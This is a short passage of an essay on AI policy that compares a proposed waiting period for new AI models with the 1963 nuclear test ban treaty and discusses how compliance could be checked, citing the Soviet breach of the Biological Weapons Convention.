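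The treaty therefore greatly reduced fallout but didn't stop the arms race. A short waiting period for AI could have a similar result if companies obeyed it while the rest of the race continued. The treaty was still worthwhile, because it protected people from a real harm and helped make later agreements possible. Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline less than two months before signing the treaty, had been negotiating over tests for nearly five years, and had recently come close to nuclear war over Cuba.

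Checking compliance is harder for AI. Large data centres use so much electricity that outsiders can often find them, but a satellite can't show whether a company is using a new model for research during a 14-day wait. Checking that requires someone inside the building. American companies have begun to admit evaluators, and a treaty with China would need a similar arrangement there that both governments trusted.

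The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons it had promised to give up.
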